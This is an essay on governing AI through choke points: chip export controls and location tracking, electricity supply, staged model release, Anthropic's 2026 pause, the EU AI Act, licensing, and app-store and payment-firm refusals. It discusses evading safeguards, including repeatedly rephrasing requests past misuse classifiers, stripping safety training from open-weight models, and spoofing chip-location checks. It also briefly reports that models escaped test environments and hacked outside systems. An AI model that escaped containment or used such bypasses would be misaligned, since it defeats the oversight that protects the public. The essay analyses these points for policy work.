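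High profits should also attract new competitors. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* argues that inferring a lack of competition from a small number of firms gets causality backwards, because firms innovate to reshape their markets. Amazon, for example, entered markets because high margins signalled an opportunity. Competitors can enter fastest where they mainly need code. SK hynix's 80 percent operating margin gives other firms a reason to make high-bandwidth memory, but a newcomer would need years to build the factories and learn the process.

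Economists disagree about whether American markets have become more concentrated. One study that Akimitsu cites found that average markups over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent. Another found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019. Both periods began long before coding agents existed, so we can't learn much about the agents' effects from either result.

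A crash could undo some of the dispersal. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with railroads, unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of past infrastructure booms are missing this time. Open-weight models may be an exception because people could keep using them after their developers failed.

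Antitrust authorities could block such purchases or make companies open their services to competitors. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma prefers enforcement to proposals for the US government to take a financial stake in leading AI companies. He thinks such a stake would inflate the AI bubble further. A government that owned shares would also lose money if it weakened the companies it was supposed to police.

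Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are foreign or state-controlled. That seems too strong for foreign companies, since the European Commission has fined Apple. The argument is more convincing for foreign governments, because an American court that can order Google to share search data still can't order China to license a shipment of gallium.

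## Chips and electricity as safety levers

A government that can keep chips from a foreign rival could also keep them from a developer that ignores safety rules. A choke point becomes a safety lever when its holder uses it to make AI developers or users meet safety conditions. The United States has built its chip controls mostly to keep chips from foreign rivals, so they are better evidence of how well a government can withhold chips than of whether withholding them makes AI safer.

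### What makes an input a useful lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than anything else AI developers need. They give four reasons:

- **Detectable:** training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large building that uses a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable:** whoever has a chip can disconnect everyone else from it.
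- **Quantifiable:** officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- **Concentrated:** a handful of companies control several steps in making them.

An algorithm differs from chips and electricity because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The table shows how Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI and the finished model, based on judgement rather than measurement.

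| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A few holders control any choke point and can refuse others access to it. A safety lever must also let its holders tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and it helps if officials can detect and count what they control. An input can be easy to control and still make a poor lever, so we also need to ask three questions.

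The value of chips or electricity as a safety lever depends on whether controlling them reaches the dangerous activity, how long that control will last, and what harm its holder could do. A limit on chip sales does not stop someone from misusing a model already on their own computer. The limit may also lose force over time, since engineers may learn to get the same results with fewer chips, or other countries may learn to make them. And an official who can stop a reckless training run can also stop one by a political opponent or a friend's competitor.

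### What each measure can observe and stop

Governments and companies can intervene when somebody sells chips, gathers them into a cluster, rents them out or moves them.

| Measure | Who acts | What they observe | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales controls | Export officials and chip sellers | The buyer, the destination and the kind of chip | Delivery of new chips |
| Reporting of large clusters | Developers and data-centre owners, who report to a regulator | The cluster's size and planned training runs | Nothing, unless the regulator can also forbid a run |
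| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies | Who is renting and how much | The customer's access, at any time |
| Location checks | Chip designers, a regulator or a third party | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing directly, but inspectors can investigate |

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so officials can restrict sales of AI chips without affecting phones or laptops. But a seller can't take back a chip it has delivered, and it usually knows much less about what the buyer will train than about who the buyer is.

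Regulators can learn more about the work from reporting rules. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second in one data centre. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 43,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of the time, 90 days at the speed Sastry and colleagues assume. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

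Sastry and colleagues think that restricting harmful uses only after a model's release would be too late for the worst risks. Thieves can steal a finished model and run it almost anywhere, and a dangerous model could do damage inside the company before its release. Training is easier to detect because it needs far more chips in one place than running a model does.

Cloud companies can act most precisely. They know how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected, and they can cut the customer off in minutes. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to show the cloud company the results of a safety audit before renting a very large cluster. Because cloud companies earn more by approving rentals, the researchers want regulators to make the rules and the companies only to enforce them.

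A customer could try to avoid the checks by renting a tenth of the chips from each of ten companies. At present this would slow training, because the chips need very fast connections to one another. The larger gap is that customer checks don't restrain Google, Microsoft and Amazon when they train models on their own chips, so a regulator would have to inspect such companies directly.

### American export controls in late 2026

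In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips there in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, according to Reason (2025). ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. A January 2026 rule lets officials consider H200 licences case by case, subject to security and supply requirements.

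These payments give the government a reason to approve sales. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the United States would collect $2.5 billion. It would lose that money if officials blocked the sales as too dangerous.

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan its last required approval on December 3. China's government had objected in July that the measures threatened global supply chains, according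 to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

The controls sort buyers mainly by country, so a careless developer in Texas can buy all the Blackwells it can afford, while a careful one in Shanghai needs Washington's permission to buy an older chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a lead for democracies would itself make AI safer, because authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so cause a catastrophic accident. That is a reasonable argument for a lead, but American developers could also use the lead to release stronger models sooner. For the controls to work as a safety lever, somebody would also have to set conditions for the developers who are allowed to buy.

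### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee on December 3 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had followed the law. Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way.

The best-documented cases are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched about six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain about 450 chips, roughly 1 percent of what a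 run of 10^26 operations would need.

The suspected cases are much larger. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, that would buy about 150,000 chips, enough for several very large clusters. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but it did not establish that the hardware went there. C4ADS also says its totals almost certainly understate the problem. This is likely, because smugglers rarely list restricted chips in public documents.

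Front companies can also deceive the manufacturer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used them to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Enforcement is easier with only one important factory owner to watch, but that owner still has to find out who its customers are.

### Finding a chip that has moved

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require companies to check where advanced chips are after exporting them. Under the draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they could use inspections, written statements from companies or signals from the chips.

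The last method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a digital signature that identifies it. If the reply takes *t* seconds to arrive and *c* is the speed of light, then

distance ≤ *ct*/2.

Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would work badly, because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and smugglers can fake them.

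Inspectors can time a chip's reply to estimate the farthest away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A smuggler could leave the chip disconnected from the internet, in which case inspectors would know it was missing but not where it was. He might also extract the chip's secret key and let a computer in Singapore answer for it, so the method is only as reliable as the protection of the key.

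The American chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could make tracking work. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on his account.

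IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now make certain non-American cloud companies run its Fleet Intelligence software, which confirms which Nvidia chips they have and where those chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. This makes the claim that tracking is infeasible harder to believe. But the requirement applies to cloud companies that Nvidia already knows about, and a smuggler can buy through a company it doesn't cover.

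Estimates of the cost also differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Part of the difference may be that CSET also wants inspectors to visit data centres and count chips. Even a $100 million system would cost only about 0.1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter ending in October 2026.

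CSET thinks tracking would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One problem is that a chip may be resold several times, and each owner could assume that someone else was responsible for it. CSET therefore wants a single body to know where every chip should be. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, had proposed that companies notify the Commerce Department when they export, re-export or transfer ownership of controlled chips. Those notifications would give such a body the records it needs.

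Location tracking also misses the misuse of chips that stay where they should. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. If a Chinese company rented chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips would pass every location check. A check on users could identify the company, but neither check would show whether it was training a translation model or one that could help design a weapon.

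### What the holder could do

Chip controls could themselves become dangerous if they let someone shut down computers remotely. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers might gain control of such a system and that a government might use it against critics. They also worry that companies would lobby officials to restrict their competitors' computing power.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that the bill forbids a kill switch. But the text it quotes in *The Chip Security Act* only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one, which doesn't stop a company from building one or a later law from requiring one. Still, a system that can only measure distance gives its operator much less power than one that can turn chips off. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the tracking servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

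Sastry and colleagues also consider a much stronger measure, in which chips would refuse to start a very large training run until several parties had approved it with digital signatures. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks. Requiring several signatures would prevent a single official from approving a reckless project, but it would also let any signatory block a useful one, perhaps to extract a favour. If five parties each had a veto and each independently refused one safe project in ten by mistake, about 41 percent of safe projects would be blocked. Requiring any three of the five signatures would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would also let a project go ahead when two parties had good reasons to object.

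### Electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide from their power suppliers. If each chip in the 43,000-chip cluster uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws about 60 megawatts. Its developer would have to apply to a utility for power, often years before training began, and get local permission to build. The site's demand would exceed the 50 megawatts at which FERC suggests treating a customer in PJM's region as a large user.

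Electricity records are probably most useful for checking other reports. A site with 20,000 such chips should draw about 28 megawatts. If a company reported that many chips to a regulator but the site drew 60 megawatts, the difference would justify an inspection. The company would have to explain the difference, and it might have a good reason, such as using older, less efficient chips.

Power use reveals much less about what a cluster is doing. A cluster training a model and one answering customers' questions can both draw 60 megawatts. A utility might guess which is which from how demand rises and falls, but it couldn't learn what the model can do. Uranium inspectors have an easier task because highly enriched uranium has few uses, whereas the same chips can forecast the weather or look for flaws in a bank's software.

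The bodies that approve electricity supply and permits also rarely have the legal right to consider AI safety. A county can refuse a site because of noise, water use or its effect on nearby homes. A utility that turned away a developer for failing a safety test would risk a complaint of unfair treatment, and it has no staff who could judge the test. FERC's October 2026 rejection of PJM's plan for large electricity users suggests that a grid operator couldn't easily impose such a condition either.

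A legislature could solve part of this problem by requiring a safety certificate before a large AI site connects to the grid. A specialist regulator would issue the certificate, and the utility would only have to check that it existed. Developers would have a strong reason to comply, because a $50 million audit would cost far less than a one-year delay, which costs a 1-gigawatt site more than $5 billion.

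But the threat is strongest before the site opens, when nobody knows which models its owner will train there. After that, the regulator would have to threaten to cut the power, which might also cut off hospitals and banks that rent computers in the same building. Developers would know that regulators would be reluctant to do that.

Developers can also avoid a rule by building elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, so a federal rule would reach most of them at first. If the rule caused long delays, some new sites would go to the Emirates or Canada. A county rule would have even less effect, because the developer could build in the next county. Moratoriums can slow construction, which people who want slower AI development may welcome, but they delay careful and careless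 developers equally.

### How long the levers will last

Even a well-designed threshold will weaken as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and better algorithms halve this number every year (an illustrative rate). The table assumes that developers keep using the same chips for 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
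|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 43,000 | 60 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 8 megawatts |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 700 | 1 megawatt |

After six years, the cluster would use no more power than many ordinary businesses. Faster chips would make it even smaller. Researchers may also learn to split a training run efficiently across several data centres, so that no single site looks unusual. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to inspect many more companies, most of them harmless. That would intrude more on privacy and burden more businesses.

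Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. After three years, a company with the same 43,000 chips can train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. The strongest models would therefore keep coming from a few large developers, whom a regulator can find. Sastry and colleagues suggest building defences before smaller developers catch up. For example, software companies might use a strong model to find and fix flaws in their code before criminals can run an equally good one.

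How well chip controls work depends on the danger. A software company can repair a flaw in days, though its customers may take years to install the repair. Defences against a new disease may need factories and stockpiles. Chip controls might allow enough time to deal with software flaws but too little to prepare for a new disease.

Some dangerous models don't need a large cluster. Researchers trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with less than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Biden's main threshold. His order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. At the speeds used above, 43 chips could do 10^23 operations in 90 days, and they would use too little electricity to stand out.

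Models that people have already downloaded are harder still to control, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one chip and $200. Chip controls can't prevent that, but they can limit how many copies one person runs. If a server with eight chips can run 100 agents at once, a criminal who wants 100,000 agents needs 8,000 chips. He would have to rent or steal them, and a cloud company might notice. But a single agent that finds one serious flaw could still do a lot of damage.

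Using a choke point also encourages others to replace it. In the short term, Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones. In the long term, China can build its own chip industry. Akimitsu found that minerals are more concentrated at the refinery than in the ground, so the concentration depends on what countries have built as well as on geology. The same is true of chip factories, though they are much harder to build than refineries. The EUV machines TSMC relies on took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

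Reason argues that US controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency while doing little to slow its AI companies. Its example is DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that used less advanced chips but produced results comparable to ChatGPT's. The model shows that Chinese developers can do a lot with limited hardware, but the limits may still have had an effect, because DeepSeek might have done better with more chips.

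China's purchases suggest that it hasn't yet replaced American chips. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, even though it was trying to promote domestic chips. If Chinese chips had been as good and as plentiful, those companies would have had little reason to buy from Nvidia.

A safety condition should give buyers less reason to look for substitutes than a ban does. If a developer can get all the chips it wants by spending $50 million a year on audits, and an independent supply would cost $100 billion, it will pay for the audits. A country that can't buy the chips on any terms has to go without or spend the $100 billion, and once it has built its own factories, its developers will no longer need to accept anyone else's safety conditions.

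## Model access, distribution and licences as safety levers

A regulator who misses a training run can still act on the finished model. As long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers, people can use it only through accounts that the developer can close. App stores can also refuse to list products built on it, and payment firms can refuse to process their sales. These measures can limit misuse that chip controls can't, but they come after somebody has built a model with the dangerous ability.

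### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a model first to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to selected partners and finally to all paying customers. At each stage the developer can look for misuse, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't undo the release once it has published the model's parameters.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early model that could write passable news stories, in 2019. The company worried about spam and disinformation, so it published a small version in February and the largest in November. In August, two graduate students announced that they had rebuilt the largest version with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The delay gave researchers some time to study whether readers believed the model's writing, but it didn't keep the model from people willing to copy it. A leading model now costs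 far more to copy, so only a few well-funded rivals can do so before its developer releases it.

Delaying a model's general release is most useful if defenders get the model first, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview. Once everyone has access, the developer relies on misuse classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which are for help with a cyberattack. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the others would stop 990 dangerous requests and miss ten. It would also block about 10,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from security staff whose questions resemble an attacker's.

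An attacker can also rephrase a blocked request. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give him an even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore has to close his account and stop him from opening another, which is difficult unless it knows who he is. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to show a government ID before they can use certain models. An ID check makes a ban harder to evade, though it doesn't reveal what a customer plans to do.

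Developers can't yet restrict access to specific groups of users as precisely as a government might want. The US order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

### Anthropic's pause

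On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei did not think the classifiers were good enough yet for more capable models.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said he would extend this delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. The separate pause on releases has no set end date; it depends on the classifiers.

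Anthropic can enforce the pause on its customers by not releasing the model, but it can't make its rivals wait. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. An ability that Anthropic withholds in December could therefore be on sale elsewhere by the spring. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July, warned that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

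The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

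Customers and governments can't hold Anthropic to its pause either. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company weakened its safety pledge and released a powerful model it had earlier withheld. It may have had good reasons, but a company that sets its own conditions can also change them. Investors didn't punish it for the November announcement. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

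A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons can also keep using it internally, which gives the developer an advantage if the model is a better coding agent than its competitors can buy. Anthropic says it has limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

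### Conditions for entering a market

The European Union can make a developer's access to its market depend on safety. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

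For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer that made 15 percent of its sales in Europe would lose five times the maximum fine in revenue if it were excluded from that market for a year. But exclusion would also deprive European businesses of the model, so the Commission may hesitate to use its strongest power.

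These powers may soon get their first serious use. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Johnson recounts that over the summer, models from several companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked into outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could put these tests outside the Commission's authority. Control over market access gives regulators strong leverage over products, but possibly little over what developers do before they have anything to sell.

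The United States has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a September 2026 agreement between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

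In December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are due. Deadlines still help, because outsiders can see who misses them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

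Amodei has proposed a federal law that would go further. The table compares it with the two existing arrangements.

| | EU AI Act | White House accord | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding if Congress passes it |
| Who checks the developer | European Commission | Its own safety team and board, and auditors it hires | Government agencies or testers they license, and evaluators inside the company |
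| What a developer risks by refusing | A fine or loss of the EU market | Embarrassment | A block on training or releasing the model |

### Licensing the developers

A government could require a licence for the company, approval for each model, or both. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body a few months later, but Congress did not create one.

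A company licence gives the regulator a powerful threat, because revoking it could stop all the company's work at once. But revoking it could also cut off hundreds of thousands of businesses that have done nothing wrong. Refusing approval for one new model is easier, since nobody depends on it yet.

Amodei's plan is closer to approval for each model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved too. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause was warranted. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government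 should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had said in June that mandatory tests should cover four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

A licence can also limit its holder's liability, as the model bill on medical AI would do by capping some damages. Amodei opposes this for frontier AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low.

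As with medical licences, the cost is hardest on small companies. If testing a model cost $20 million, Anthropic could cover it with less than three hours of sales at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up might have to spend most of its money on it. A law could exempt models below a capability threshold, but a start-up would lose the exemption once it built something that could compete with the leaders.

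### When stores and payment firms refuse

Some of the best evidence on distribution levers comes from action against services that make sexual images of real people, because the harm is clear and outsiders have counted the services.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported finding 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could produce such images. Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps identified. It later restored two after their developers submitted new versions that Apple said addressed its concerns, which left 26 of the 47, or 55 percent, out of the store. Restoring an app can be consistent with the purpose of refusing it, which is to make developers remove the harmful function. But Apple had approved all 47 apps, and its users could still reach similar services through a web browser.

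Payment firms can also influence what websites host. Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, allowed models trained to imitate particular people. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, mostly on Civitai. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful consumer computer, so chip controls would not have helped. In May 2025, under pressure from payment firms, Civitai banned models of real people.

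Within about two months, the news site 404 Media found that users had reposted more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about one in seven of the Oxford total, though the two counts used different methods and neither included private copies. Determined users could still get the models, though the ban probably made them harder for casual users to find. Civitai's card processor dropped the site despite the ban, because it still allowed other explicit AI images.

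A supplier's refusal can have a lasting effect when the service it cuts off has no substitute ready. In the same month, MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they could not continue because of the loss of data. Other sites have kept their suppliers. The publication Indicator examined 85 websites that "undress" people in photographs and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Those two companies could have disrupted most of these sites, at least until the sites found new hosts.

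Payment firms may also refuse too many products. A processor that takes 3 percent of $1 million in sales earns $30,000, which is hardly worth the risk of a lawsuit, so it may drop a whole category instead of checking each product. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, after pressure from payment firms. Developers had little chance to argue their case, because they were not the payment firms' customers and the firms owed them no explanation.

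Insurers have more power over a hospital or bank that wants to use an AI model than over an anonymous website, which can operate without liability cover. They can demand an audit before providing cover, but this works only if the customer fears being sued. Keeping developers and users liable, as Amodei proposes for AI companies, would therefore also give insurers more power.

### Telling a safety rule from a barrier to rivals

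A company that helps write safety rules may write them to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, which could mean that competitors share the concern, or that all three would benefit from limits that newcomers couldn't meet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it is meant to control.

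Nobody can read an executive's motives, but outsiders can check how a restriction works:

- **Published criteria:** can a refused customer find out what would change the decision?
- **Equal terms:** do the holder's own products and partners have to meet the same conditions as its competitors?
- **Outside review:** can somebody who doesn't profit from the refusal examine the evidence and overturn it?
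- **An end date:** does the restriction expire unless somebody justifies renewing it?

Besanson would turn some of these tests into legal duties by requiring model providers to offer non-discriminatory terms and to state how a restricted model can reach general release.

The US order of June 2026 does badly on the first two tests. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards against some hacking tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The order applied to two models from one company. Fortune (2026) reported that when the government lifted the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He could have meant a security fix or a political concession.

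*Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raises the possibility that national security was a pretext. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply chain risk. But failing the tests doesn't prove bad faith. If officials had found a working way around the safeguards, publishing it would have helped attackers. They could still have shown the evidence to an independent reviewer in confidence. Such review matters most when the reasons have to stay secret. The restriction was at least short. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after announcing the suspension.

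Anthropic's November pause is easier to defend. The company gave its reason and has let evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside it with "employee-like access", though it still decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. Anthropic also loses sales that competitors can take, so the pause probably isn't meant to exclude them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a law that would bind those competitors, even if Anthropic proposed it for the same reasons. Karpf's objection is therefore a good argument against letting Anthropic set the thresholds, but a weaker one against having thresholds at all.

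### Models that people can download

Most of these levers stop working once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because users no longer need an account and can remove the classifiers. Even an order from the European Commission to withdraw the model would not remove the copies people already have.

A government can still act before a model is published. It could require developers to test the model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for six months and publish the parameters only if the misuse it saw was tolerable. That delay would hurt small developers and researchers, who rely on open-weight models to avoid depending on a closed provider.

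After a developer publishes a model, the remaining levers act on services built with it. A cloud company can refuse to run the model for a suspicious customer, Apple can reject an app that uses it, and a payment firm can stop the app's owner from collecting money. None of them can stop a person who runs the model at home and sells nothing.

A rule in one country also can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model. If Chinese open-weight models are six to 12 months behind American ones, withholding an American model gives software companies roughly that long to fix the flaws that model can find.
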